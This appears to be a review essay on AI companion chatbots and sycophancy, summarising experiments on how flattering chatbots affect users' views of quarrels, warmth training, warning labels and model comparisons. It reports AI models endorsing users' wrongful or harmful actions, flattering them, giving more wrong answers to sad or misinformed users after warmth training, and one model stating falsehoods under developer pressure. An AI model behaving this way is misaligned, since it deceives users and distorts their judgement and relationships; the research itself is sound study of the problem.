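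Relationship-seeking is also different from responsiveness. A model can claim to have had a lonely childhood without paying attention to anything the user says, and users probably tire of such claims. Participants easily noticed when the chatbot remembered their earlier conversations, but this made little difference to most outcomes. That result is harder to dismiss, because a friend who understands someone would presumably remember things about them.

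In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI and examined chat histories from 237 of them. Unlike the work by Li and Kirk, this was not an experiment. People who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being than other users. Among those who named companionship as their main purpose, the difference was larger for people who were more willing to disclose personal information. A Stanford University announcement (2026) calls the disclosure result especially striking because disclosure between people tends to have the opposite effect. The article was published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

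The result is weaker than that suggests. Only about 12% of the sample, roughly 130 people, named companionship as their main purpose. When the researchers instead classified people by how they described their relationship with the chatbot, the link with disclosure shrank from −0.38 to −0.11 and could have been due to chance. Existing distress may also explain the result. Among the most revealing conversations, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People in that state have a lot to disclose, and they were probably unhappy before they opened the app. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also found that people who used chatbots more intensively overall tended to report higher well-being.

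Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack", and the two experiments fit that description better than the survey does. In both, talking to a supportive chatbot improved people's mood for a while but had no lasting benefit that the researchers could detect. Neither gives much reason to think it made people worse off. Human responsiveness is also a less certain standard than it looks, because much of the evidence that it benefits couples is correlational. Four weeks of short chats with a human stranger might not have improved anyone's health either. The experiments did not test whether feeling valued by a chatbot makes people less defensive, as thinking about a responsive friend seems to. That may be the most useful question to answer for a chatbot that sometimes has to disagree with its users.

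### Relationships that ask nothing of the user

*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) applies more than fifty years of relationship research to chatbots and concludes that relationships with them have some features of close relationships. A user and a chatbot can influence each other and talk often, over a long time, about many different things. The chatbot can respond in ways that feel supportive and help the user grow. But it makes only superficial requests, such as asking how the user's day went, and never needs an early-morning lift to the airport. Users therefore miss what people gain from negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for them, and the relationship may reinforce bad habits.

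The argument is persuasive about practice. When a couple can't agree whose parents to visit at Christmas, each has to find out what the other wants and how much it matters, and then one of them has to give something up. Someone who spends most evenings with a chatbot gets little practice at this. Keeler and Murphy (2026), in *Chatbots and human-human relationships*, worry that people may also socialise less if they can have the benefits of a relationship without the effort of maintaining one, though they present this as a question for research. Li offers a similar explanation for her results, but her experiment didn't vary how much support students could give, so it can't confirm that a lack of giving caused them.

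Some users try to look after their chatbots. Julian De Freitas argues that people care for AI companions as well as becoming attached to them, according to a summary by Harvard D3. Zhang and colleagues cite research on users of Replika, a companion app, who came to believe that it had emotional needs and that they owed it something. In Kirk's experiment, 44% of participants gave up extra time at the end to say goodbye.

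Developers could encourage this by making companions more demanding, but that wouldn't answer the criticism. If a chatbot acts hurt whenever its user goes out with friends, the user may stay in. A sacrifice is worth making when someone needs it, but this one would benefit nobody except perhaps the company. A chatbot could more sensibly direct the user's effort towards other people. ElliQ, a robot companion for older adults, already prompts its users to contact loved ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*.

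Moreover, Smith, Bradbury and Karney show only that a chatbot would make a poor substitute for a spouse. Few people think therapy is worthless because patients don't negotiate with their therapists about Christmas. A chatbot could likewise be useful to someone who has a spouse and wants to think through a quarrel at midnight.

### Can care be real without cost or feeling?

Wenger and colleagues describe a recipient-focused view of empathy, on which the source of support matters less than whether the recipient feels comforted and has their needs met. On this view, AI has some advantages, since it doesn't tire of other people's troubles and is available to those who have nobody else. The psychologist Mark Thornton says chatbots learned how to console people by training on enormous amounts of human writing. "We are getting a synthesis of human empathy," he told the Association for Psychological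 Science, comparing it to averaging a crowd's guesses about the weight of a cow.

Critics reply that this empathy is fake, and perhaps deceptive, because a chatbot feels nothing. Many users don't seem to be deceived. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), based on a survey of 204 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and on 30 interviews, found that people became deeply attached to chatbots while denying that they had "real" human qualities. But a chatbot's design can make this distinction less clear. In Telari's first experiment, the warm chatbot seemed more capable of emotion, and a month with Kirk's relationship-seeking versions raised people's belief that AI is conscious by about five points out of 100. If users feel cared for partly because a developer has encouraged them to believe the chatbot is conscious, their comfort depends on a claim the developer has no grounds to make.

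Another difficulty with the recipient-focused view is that people can feel better without being better off, as the girls in Amanda Rose's research on co-rumination did. If the source of support doesn't matter, its effects matter more, and a few weeks of AI support have so far had little lasting effect.

A separate objection concerns effort. The Association for Psychological Science reports that people value empathy partly for the time and effort it takes, and that some researchers, such as Molly Crockett, distinguish "thin" from "thick" empathy on such grounds. One reason to value effort is that it suggests someone will help again. A friend who stays on the phone until two in the morning would probably help next week too. A chatbot's reply at that hour isn't evidence of this kind, because it shows only that the service is running. The psychologist Desmond Ong says that empathy between people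 builds a relationship they can turn to later.

However, an act can be caring without much effort or feeling. A nurse at the end of a double shift may feel nothing for a patient, and checking his drip may take her ten seconds. She still cares for him in the sense that matters to him, because she reliably acts for his good, even when he would rather she left him alone. A chatbot could care in a similar sense, but its reliability depends on how a company has trained it and what the company later changes.

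Mark Davis, who studies empathy, recommends asking exactly what an AI is supposed to provide. Dividing perceived partner responsiveness into its parts makes this possible. A user who thinks a chatbot has understood her quarrel can check its reply against what she wrote. If she thinks it feels affection for her, she is probably wrong. Whether its advice serves her welfare may depend on the chatbot, and she can't judge that by how warm the reply is.

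## What does a flattering chatbot do to people and their relationships?

Researchers have randomly assigned people to chatbots that flatter them or to ones that don't, then compared what they think and intend afterwards. Flattery clearly affects how people see their own quarrels just after a conversation. The evidence on longer-term effects comes mainly from one three-week trial, which found small effects.

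### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues began by measuring how often chatbots endorse what users have done or plan to do. They sent three sets of messages to 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. The first set contained 3,027 ordinary requests for personal advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other members vote on whether they were in the wrong. In all of these posts, the vote had gone against the writer. The third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

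A language model then judged whether each reply explicitly endorsed the action.

| Messages | Endorsement by models (average) | Endorsement by people |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | about 87% | 39% |
| Posts in which the forum faulted the writer | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about harmful actions | 47% | No comparison |

The article describes the first difference as 48% more endorsement than people gave. This appears to mean 48 percentage points, because the chart shows each model's distance from the human rate of 39%. The second row has a zero because of how the researchers selected the posts. The results were similar when the researchers used the judgements of paid online raters instead of those from a forum of strangers, which can be harsh.

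The percentages leave out replies that took no clear position. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice counted towards the rate. So the models frequently took no clear position, but when they took one, they sided with the user far more often than people did.

Endorsement can also be hard to recognise. In an example from Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model endorsed this without using the word "right", replying that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

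### How one conversation changes people's view of a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the forum, in which voters had faulted the writer but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the voters. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. The sycophantic model endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did by default.

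Afterwards, everyone used seven-point scales to rate how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows the difference in average ratings between the sycophantic and disapproving versions.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
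| Imagined dispute, with supposed author varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had settled opinions about them. Judging by the confidence intervals, the effects in the last row are moderate for feeling in the right (roughly 0.6 standard deviations) and small for willingness to repair (about 0.25).

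Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Writing a message is closer to actual behaviour than giving a rating, although writing an apology in a survey is much easier than delivering one.

The sycophantic replies may have had these effects partly because they mentioned the other person's perspective less often. The flattering reply about the missed birthday dinner likewise leaves out what the evening meant to the sister. The effects held across differences in age, personality and attitudes to AI, so they were not confined to unusually vulnerable people.

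People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic model. In the live chats, they rated the quality of its replies about half a point higher and their likelihood of using it again about 0.6 points higher. They also trusted it more. According to Stanford, they considered the two models equally objective.

The evidence that flattery distorted people's judgement is stronger for the imagined disputes, because the forum's verdict gives some reason to think the participants were in the wrong. Nobody judged the 800 real conflicts, and some of those participants had probably behaved well. The disapproving model would have given them worse advice than the flattering one.

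### Warmth made little difference

A chatbot that flatters people usually also sounds friendly, so its tone might be what persuades them. To separate the effects of flattery and tone, Cheng and colleagues wrote four kinds of reply for the first experiment. The replies either endorsed the participant's action or disapproved of it, and were either warm and informal, like a message from a person, or neutral and machine-like.

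The chatbot's tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. It also didn't change the effect of endorsement on either. Cheng and colleagues conclude that making a sycophantic chatbot sound less friendly is unlikely to help.

The same result is encouraging for supportive disagreement, since people who were told kindly that they were wrong showed no sign of reconsidering less than those who were told coldly. However, participants read a single reply about an imagined quarrel, and a warm manner is only part of enacted responsiveness.

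Tone did make some difference to moral trust, or belief in the chatbot's integrity. Endorsement raised moral trust by about half a point less when the reply was warm. Warmth could have made disagreement seem more trustworthy or endorsement less so. The result was barely statistically significant.

The second experiment varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply. They trusted the writer more and rated the reply more highly when they believed it came from a person, but flattery affected their judgement about equally in both cases. A user can therefore be sceptical of AI in general and still be influenced by what it tells her about her own behaviour.

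### What a neutral comparison adds

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments had no neutral condition. When they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. Without a neutral condition, it is hard to know how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Suppose someone would have rated herself 4 out of 7 without any advice. A one-point gap could mean that flattery raised her rating to 5, or that criticism lowered it to 3 while flattery left it unchanged. Either result would matter to someone who needed correcting, but only the first would mean that flattery had made her judgement worse.

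*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In an additional experiment, 1,099 people each had one conversation with a chatbot about a conflict with another person. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. In the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people whose chatbot challenged them, but not significantly more than people with the neutral chatbot.

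These results suggest that criticism may account for much of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found. They aren't conclusive, because blaming someone else is different from feeling that you are in the right. If people read neutral replies as approval, a neutral chatbot may have some of the same effects as a flattering one.

### Comparing a chatbot with friends and family

The main research by Ibrahim and colleagues consists of five studies with 3,075 US adults and 12,766 conversations. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to agree with users and support their views. For the neutral version, they generated an ordinary reply and then had the model remove any "validating or affirming language", which seems to cover both validation and endorsement. In the last two studies, they added a challenging version that questioned users' views and offered counterarguments.

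They report many of their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The first study asked 228 people what support they would want when discussing a personal problem. They valued emotional support, such as understanding and care, much more from someone close to them than from an AI (d = 0.77). The same was true of esteem support, such as recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64). They valued practical information about equally from both.

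In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the chatbots. They rated the sycophantic version as giving more emotional support (d = 0.54) and esteem support (d = 0.73) than the neutral one, but no more useful information. Emotional and esteem support are what people mainly look for in friends and relatives.

The third study examined what people expected from a friend, partner or relative after talking to a chatbot. The 592 participants named someone they would normally confide in about their problem. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, they expected making that person understand to take more effort (d = 0.18), and they felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both effects are small and concern imagined conversations. Some participants may have been less interested in talking to a friend because the chatbot had given them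 what they needed.

### The three-week trial

In the fourth study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. They chose from 16 topics about possibly unwise decisions, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Flattery could easily be harmful on these topics, so the effects might be weaker for people who mostly discuss other things.

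The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one. A positive number means the sycophantic group scored higher, and an asterisk marks results unlikely to be due to chance.

| Outcome | Effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Seeking personal advice from the chatbot rather than from close friends and family | 0.19* |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot, relative to other people | 0.25* |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20* |
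| Time spent with other people | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 |
| Rating oneself above specific people in one's life | 0.11 |

Average satisfaction with real-world interactions was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person with the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. An effect this small would be hard to notice in one person's life, but it could matter across hundreds of millions of users.

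The sycophantic group spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that its members came to judge those people by a higher standard because the chatbot made them feel understood with so little effort. On average, people who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Statistical analysis linked this narrower gap to lower satisfaction.

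The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the gap on its own. Someone who had just quarrelled with her friends would probably feel less understood by them and less satisfied with their company, whatever chatbot she was using. The sycophantic chatbot's advice was also more self-focused and less considerate of others, so people who followed it may have had worse conversations.

It is also unclear whether flattery lowered satisfaction or the neutral chatbot raised it, for instance by helping people see a friend's point of view. This is because the researchers measured satisfaction in weekly surveys that the group without a chatbot did not fill in.

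A more important limitation for companion design is that the trial cannot show whether people felt understood because the chatbot endorsed their views or because it acknowledged their feelings. The sycophantic chatbot supported users and agreed with them, while the neutral one took no side and had its validating language removed. If acknowledgement was responsible, an honest chatbot that acknowledged feelings well might also make friends seem less understanding by comparison.

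People felt slightly more understood by both the sycophantic and neutral chatbots as the weeks passed, even though neither chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people felt less understood over time. The two experiments used different models and tasks, either of which might explain the difference. In both experiments, a more pleasing chatbot did not improve people's emotional well-being more than the alternatives did.

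### Why flattery didn't make people humbler

When people feel understood and valued by other people, they seem to become more intellectually humble. The sycophantic chatbot made users feel more understood than the neutral one did, but it did not make them any humbler. The trial had about 340 people in each group, so it would probably have detected a difference in humility unless that difference was fairly small.

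One interpretation is that feeling understood by a machine doesn't provide the security that comes from being valued by a person. A chatbot can't reject anyone, so its approval may do little to ease the fear of rejection. But the result has at least three other possible explanations:

- The neutral chatbot was already fairly responsive. Many of the experiments between people compared a responsive partner with an unresponsive one, which is a much larger contrast.
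- Agreement may have cancelled out the benefit. Feeling understood could make people more willing to admit mistakes, while hearing that they were right gave them fewer mistakes to admit.
- The benefit may have been brief. Experiments between people often measured humility minutes after participants thought about a partner, whereas the trial measured it in a survey at the end.

The result is therefore good evidence that three weeks of flattery don't make people humbler than three weeks of impartial replies, but weak evidence about the effects of a responsive chatbot in general. A better test would compare three chatbots, one that is attentive and endorses what users say, one that is equally attentive but doesn't endorse it, and one that is inattentive.

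The result is also mildly reassuring, because flattery didn't make people less humble either. They tended slightly to rate themselves above the people they knew, but this could have been due to chance.

### Which chatbot people choose

In the last of the five studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each version without knowing which was which. When the researchers asked which one they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the roughly one third expected by chance.

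People who chose the flattering chatbot were especially likely to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said it was the most objective.

Participants had only three turns with each chatbot, which gave them little time to judge its advice. The researchers created the challenging version by inserting a hidden exchange in which a user told the model to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning. Participants could not choose a chatbot designed to show understanding and then disagree, so someone who wanted to feel understood had good reason to pick the flattering one, even if they didn't particularly want to hear that they were right.

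Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose a chatbot's style probably won't protect them from sycophancy. That seems right for the styles in this study, although 45% of people chose one of the other two styles.

### Do warnings help?

Another way to protect users is to tell them that a chatbot may flatter them. Some legislative proposals would require warning labels on chatbots, and Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether such labels work. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o that treated whatever they had done as reasonable and justified. Participants saw one of four versions of the chat screen:

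- no label
- a label telling them that the chatbot was an AI
- a label that added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong
- a label that also warned of harm to relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect, presumably because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. The two warnings about sycophancy had small effects. They reduced moral trust (d = −0.18 and −0.16) and made people see the chatbot as less objective and less worth returning to. Neither warning detectably reduced how understood, validated and cared for people felt, or how right they thought they were. The warnings also did not make people more willing to repair the relationship.

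People can know that a chatbot tends to flatter its users and still feel understood by it. This complicates the idea that praise works only if people think it is sincere. A general warning about flattery may also be easy to ignore, because a user can accept that the chatbot agrees with people who are wrong without suspecting that she is one of them.

The study's title is slightly too strong. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a label as ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. For feeling in the right, the data did not rule that out for either sycophancy warning. The best estimates were reductions of 0.08 and 0.09, but the true reduction could be as large as about 0.2. The best estimates were also not much smaller than the 0.11 by which the warnings lowered perceived objectivity. So the warnings may have helped a little,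 but even a reduction of 0.2 would offset only about a third of the difference between flattery and disapproval in the earlier live chats.

Changing the model's replies is more promising. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest having the model offer several perspectives or ask questions before responding to the user's view. Stanford reports that the researchers who ran the earlier experiments found that even telling a model to begin with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

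### How far current models differ

The live conversations in these experiments used GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. Its age matters less for the findings about how flattery affects people, because the researchers instructed the model to flatter, though a newer model given the same instructions might flatter more skilfully. The finding that models often endorse wrongdoing is more likely to be out of date, since Cheng and colleagues submitted their article in October 2025.

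Developers' tests suggest that sycophancy has fallen considerably since GPT-4o. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5 and 4 for its reasoning version. *Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* (2026) reports that the three Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than the earlier Opus 4.1 on measures of sycophancy and encouraging delusions. In June 2026, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which suggests that reducing flattery can make a model too discouraging.

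The headline results from autumn 2026 are less specific. They combine many kinds of behaviour, so they can't be converted into a rate of sycophancy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than in Claude Opus 5 and describes the model as "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models. When a developer's instructions told it to state something false, it complied more often if it judged that the falsehood would do little harm. Later that month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported the company's best result yet on the same broad set of simulated scenarios.

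These scores also can't be compared directly with the 51% endorsement rate on the forum posts, because the companies use their own scenarios and scoring. A 70% reduction on an internal test might mean a much smaller reduction in conversations about family quarrels. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research that found sycophancy in real conversations was most common in relationship advice. Current assistants probably flatter people substantially less than GPT-4o did, but testing them on the same 2,000 posts would give a much clearer answer.

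Better assistants also don't guarantee better companions. A company that builds a companion on someone else's model can write its own instructions for it, and the researchers made GPT-4o take the user's side using only written instructions.

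## Can a language model be warm without agreeing more?

A company that writes instructions for a companion will almost certainly ask for warmth. Warm disagreement is easy to write deliberately, and the experiment that paired friendly and neutral wording with approval and disapproval relied on it. But a model trained to be warm might also start agreeing with people when it shouldn't. The most direct test so far found that this happens, though several other studies suggest it doesn't have to.

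### Training five models to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to sound warmer, with more empathy, informal wording and validating language, but with the same meaning and facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer than the originals.

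The researchers asked both versions of each model questions with checkable answers. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the subject. The warm models' error rates were higher on all four sets of questions, by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine.

To imitate how people talk to a companion, the researchers also added remarks to the questions, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately" or "I think the Earth is flat".

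| Added to the question | Extra wrong answers from warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from separate statistical analyses, and in the one used for the last row, the gap on plain questions is 6.8 points. Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness made no clear difference. The article's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

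The table's row for sadness is the worrying one for companion models, because sad people are among their most likely users. The table also shows that agreement with a stated belief explains only part of the increase in errors. The warm models' error rate was about seven points higher even when the user had offered no opinion, and that gap grew by roughly four more points when the user stated a false belief. Some of the errors on plain questions may still come from accommodating the user, since a question about a myth can suggest that the user hopes it is true. The Oxford Internet Institute's web page of the same title (2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

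Retraining a model on anything can make it worse, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and unemotional "cold" style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. All but the smallest of the warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and the warm models refused harmful requests about as often. The warm models' replies were shorter, but a 7.0-point gap in error rates remained after accounting for length.

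This is good evidence that the warm rewriting caused the errors, although the cold and warm replies may have differed in more than warmth. It is weaker evidence about finished products. When the researchers simply instructed three models to be warm, the losses were smaller and less consistent, though they reached 14 points for one model when users stated false beliefs. Commercial developers may use more elaborate training, and all five models were old by late 2026. The questions also had right answers, which most family quarrels don't. Ibrahim and colleagues report early signs that the warm models also affirmed users too readily when giving personal advice.

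### Why warmth might bring agreement with it

One possible cause is the human writing that models learn from. People soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect friendships, so in ordinary text "I'm so sorry" may come before "you're right" more often than before "you're wrong". If a model has learned that pattern, training it to use more sympathetic phrases could also make it agree more, even if every example in that training is accurate.

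The other possible cause is the training that models receive before they are trained to be warmer. If human raters rewarded kind replies over correct ones, a model may already favour harmony over accuracy when the two conflict, and warmth training could strengthen that tendency.

The warm training examples probably contributed to the problem. They came from a general collection of chats about coding, facts, creative writing and advice, in which few replies would have had to contradict someone who was upset. So the models saw thousands of examples of warmth but perhaps hardly any of warm disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding such examples, for instance from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They did not test either remedy, and their experiment can't show which cause matters more. But on both accounts, the link between warmth and agreement comes from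 the models' training data, which developers can change.

### Which parts of sycophancy people like

If people experienced warmth and flattery as the same thing, they would like or dislike both together. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, asked 877 people in three studies to read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and then rate the chatbot. In the second and third studies, the chatbot had instructions either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. The researchers started with 30 statements and kept eight, which measure three things:

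- Uncritical agreement: supporting the user's viewpoint without disagreeing or questioning assumptions.
- Obsequiousness: excessive flattery, eagerness to please and trying to get into the user's good graces.
- Excitement: enthusiasm about the conversation and about engaging with the user.

The table shows how strongly each one correlated with readers' other opinions of the chatbot, in the second and third studies respectively.

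| Opinion of the chatbot | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | .34, .34 | .09, −.06 | .45, .45 |
| Trust | −.01, .02 | −.26, −.34 | .24, .25 |
| Quality of its information | −.08, .00 | −.27, −.33 | .26, .26 |
| Wish to use it | .01, .07 | −.18, −.23 | .29, .32 |

Readers liked excitement and disliked obsequiousness. Gushing praise also had no clear link with seeming empathetic, so a developer could probably remove it without losing anything. Agreement is harder to deal with because readers saw more empathy in chatbots that agreed. They may have inferred empathy from agreement, much as speakers seem to infer that someone is listening well when that person agrees with them.

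The difference between the two chatbots in the second study is more encouraging. The flattering chatbot scored 4.46 out of 5 for uncritical agreement, and the challenging one scored 2.70. For excitement, they scored 3.93 and 3.51. The challenging chatbot therefore agreed uncritically far less while seeming only a little less enthusiastic. However, a chatbot can sound enthusiastic without showing care or understanding.

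The loss was much larger when language models rated the same kind of conversation. Rehani and colleagues had three models score 838 conversations, and GPT-4 gave the flattering chatbots 4.92 for excitement and the challenging ones 2.76. The human raters read only a small selection of these conversations, which may explain some of the difference between human and model ratings. Still, a developer who relied on a model's ratings could overestimate how cold disagreement sounds to people.

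The readers were also outsiders. Rehani and colleagues point out that flattery may be harder to notice when you receive it yourself, because praise for your own opinion can seem like good judgement.

### When more validation stops helping

Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, looked for the point at which support becomes excessive. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write five replies to each of a set of conflicts:

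1. Critical: questions the user's perspective.
2. Neutral: neither supports nor opposes it.
3. Affirmative: politely validates it to a limited extent.
4. Sycophantic: takes the user's side and praises them.
5. Hyper-sycophantic: glorifies the user's perspective.

In two surveys, 501 people rated replies to personal conflicts and 502 rated replies to conflicts at work. Trust and perceived competence were higher for neutral or affirmative replies than for critical ones, but fell as replies became sycophantic. Warmth was lowest for critical replies and generally highest for affirmative ones. In strained personal relationships, however, warmth rose again for the most sycophantic replies. This is unfortunate for companion models, since people often consult them about these conflicts.

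All these differences were very unlikely to be due to chance, but flattery changed how sycophantic a reply seemed much more than it changed people's trust. The F statistic, which compares the differences between levels with the variation within them, was 749 for perceived sycophancy, 142 for warmth, 61 for trust and 52 for competence.

The results suggest that a chatbot can seem warm without flattering people, but they don't show that it can seem warm while disagreeing, because none of the five levels combined disagreement with support. Yu and Rau use "validation" for everything from acknowledging a user's view to endorsing it completely, so their scale runs from unsupportive criticism to extravagant agreement. A reply that expressed understanding of the user's hurt but rejected their conclusion would have no obvious place on it. The critical replies may have seemed cold because they disagreed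 or because they offered so little support.

Yu and Rau also had ten recent models each write five replies to 20 real conflicts. The same models then scored the replies for sycophancy from 1 to 7. GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 averaged above 4.30, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest. Replies to personal conflicts were more sycophantic than replies to conflicts at work.

### Giving a model both sides of a dispute

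Between people, motive helps distinguish care from flattery. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes empathy as an effort to understand someone and sycophancy as an imitation of empathy that serves the flatterer. The paper notes that a chatbot has no such self-interest and that its flattery comes from its training and design. Tests for chatbots therefore have to judge the replies themselves.

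In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the final version of their test to 11 models. On requests for advice, the models validated users in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. They avoided direct guidance in 84%, compared with 21%, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%. A model's score for each of these three behaviours is its rate minus the human rate.

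The human replies are a questionable standard for a companion. Strangers who answer questions online can be brief and unsentimental, and most people would want a friend to acknowledge their feelings more than a fifth of the time. Cheng and colleagues accept that affirmation suits some situations and call the crowd's judgement a pragmatic baseline.

Their measure of moral sycophancy avoids this problem. They took 1,591 disputes in which members of the forum r/AmITheAsshole had sided with the person posting, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. They asked each model for a one-word verdict on both versions. In one pair, a parent and daughter had argued about birth control, and the parent had told her, "You know nothing, you are young and stupid". GPT-4o told each of them that they weren't in the wrong.

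On average, the models told both sides they were not in the wrong in 48% of disputes. Cheng and colleagues also collected full replies to both versions and checked whether the model validated both people.

| Model | Told both sides they were not wrong | Validated both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 69% |
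| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68% | 64% |
| Average of all 11 models | 48% | 60% |

The first three models often validated both people but seldom cleared both of blame, which is roughly how a good mediator behaves. This is some of the best evidence that a model can be warm without agreeing more in its ordinary behaviour. It isn't conclusive, because the verdicts and the full replies came from separate requests. A model might give a firm verdict when limited to one word but obscure it in a longer, sympathetic reply.

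Simple instructions don't reliably produce this balance. When Cheng and colleagues told models to be less validating or less indirect, the models dropped validation or indirectness even where it was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" made models apply the instruction to either nearly everything or almost nothing.

The test with two versions has its own flaws. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week student project by Wang, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If the rewrite leaves out the insult, the parent may really seem blameless. Using only faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 points, though it remained substantial. The scoring also penalises a model only for clearing both people, so a model that blamed everybody would get a perfect score.

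Newer models still fail the test fairly often. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* compared the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek with the versions developers use through a programming interface. The consumer versions were generally more sycophantic, and in the most extreme case the odds of a sycophantic reply were 7.6 times higher. This fits the idea that tuning a product for warmth makes it more agreeable, but consumer versions also differ in their safety rules and other hidden instructions. DeepSeek showed the reverse pattern on moral sycophancy, with its consumer version clearing both sides in 43% of disputes, compared with 82% through the programming interface.

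### Comparing models with human supporters

*HEART* (2026) measures how well a model supports someone in distress, whereas tests of sycophancy measure a fault. It uses 300 conversations about troubles such as grief, overwork and conflict. For each conversation, three people and 16 models wrote the supporter's next message, and raters compared the messages in pairs without knowing who had written them. Human raters preferred the model's message in 46.8% of the comparisons between a model and a person, and the person's in 35.8%.

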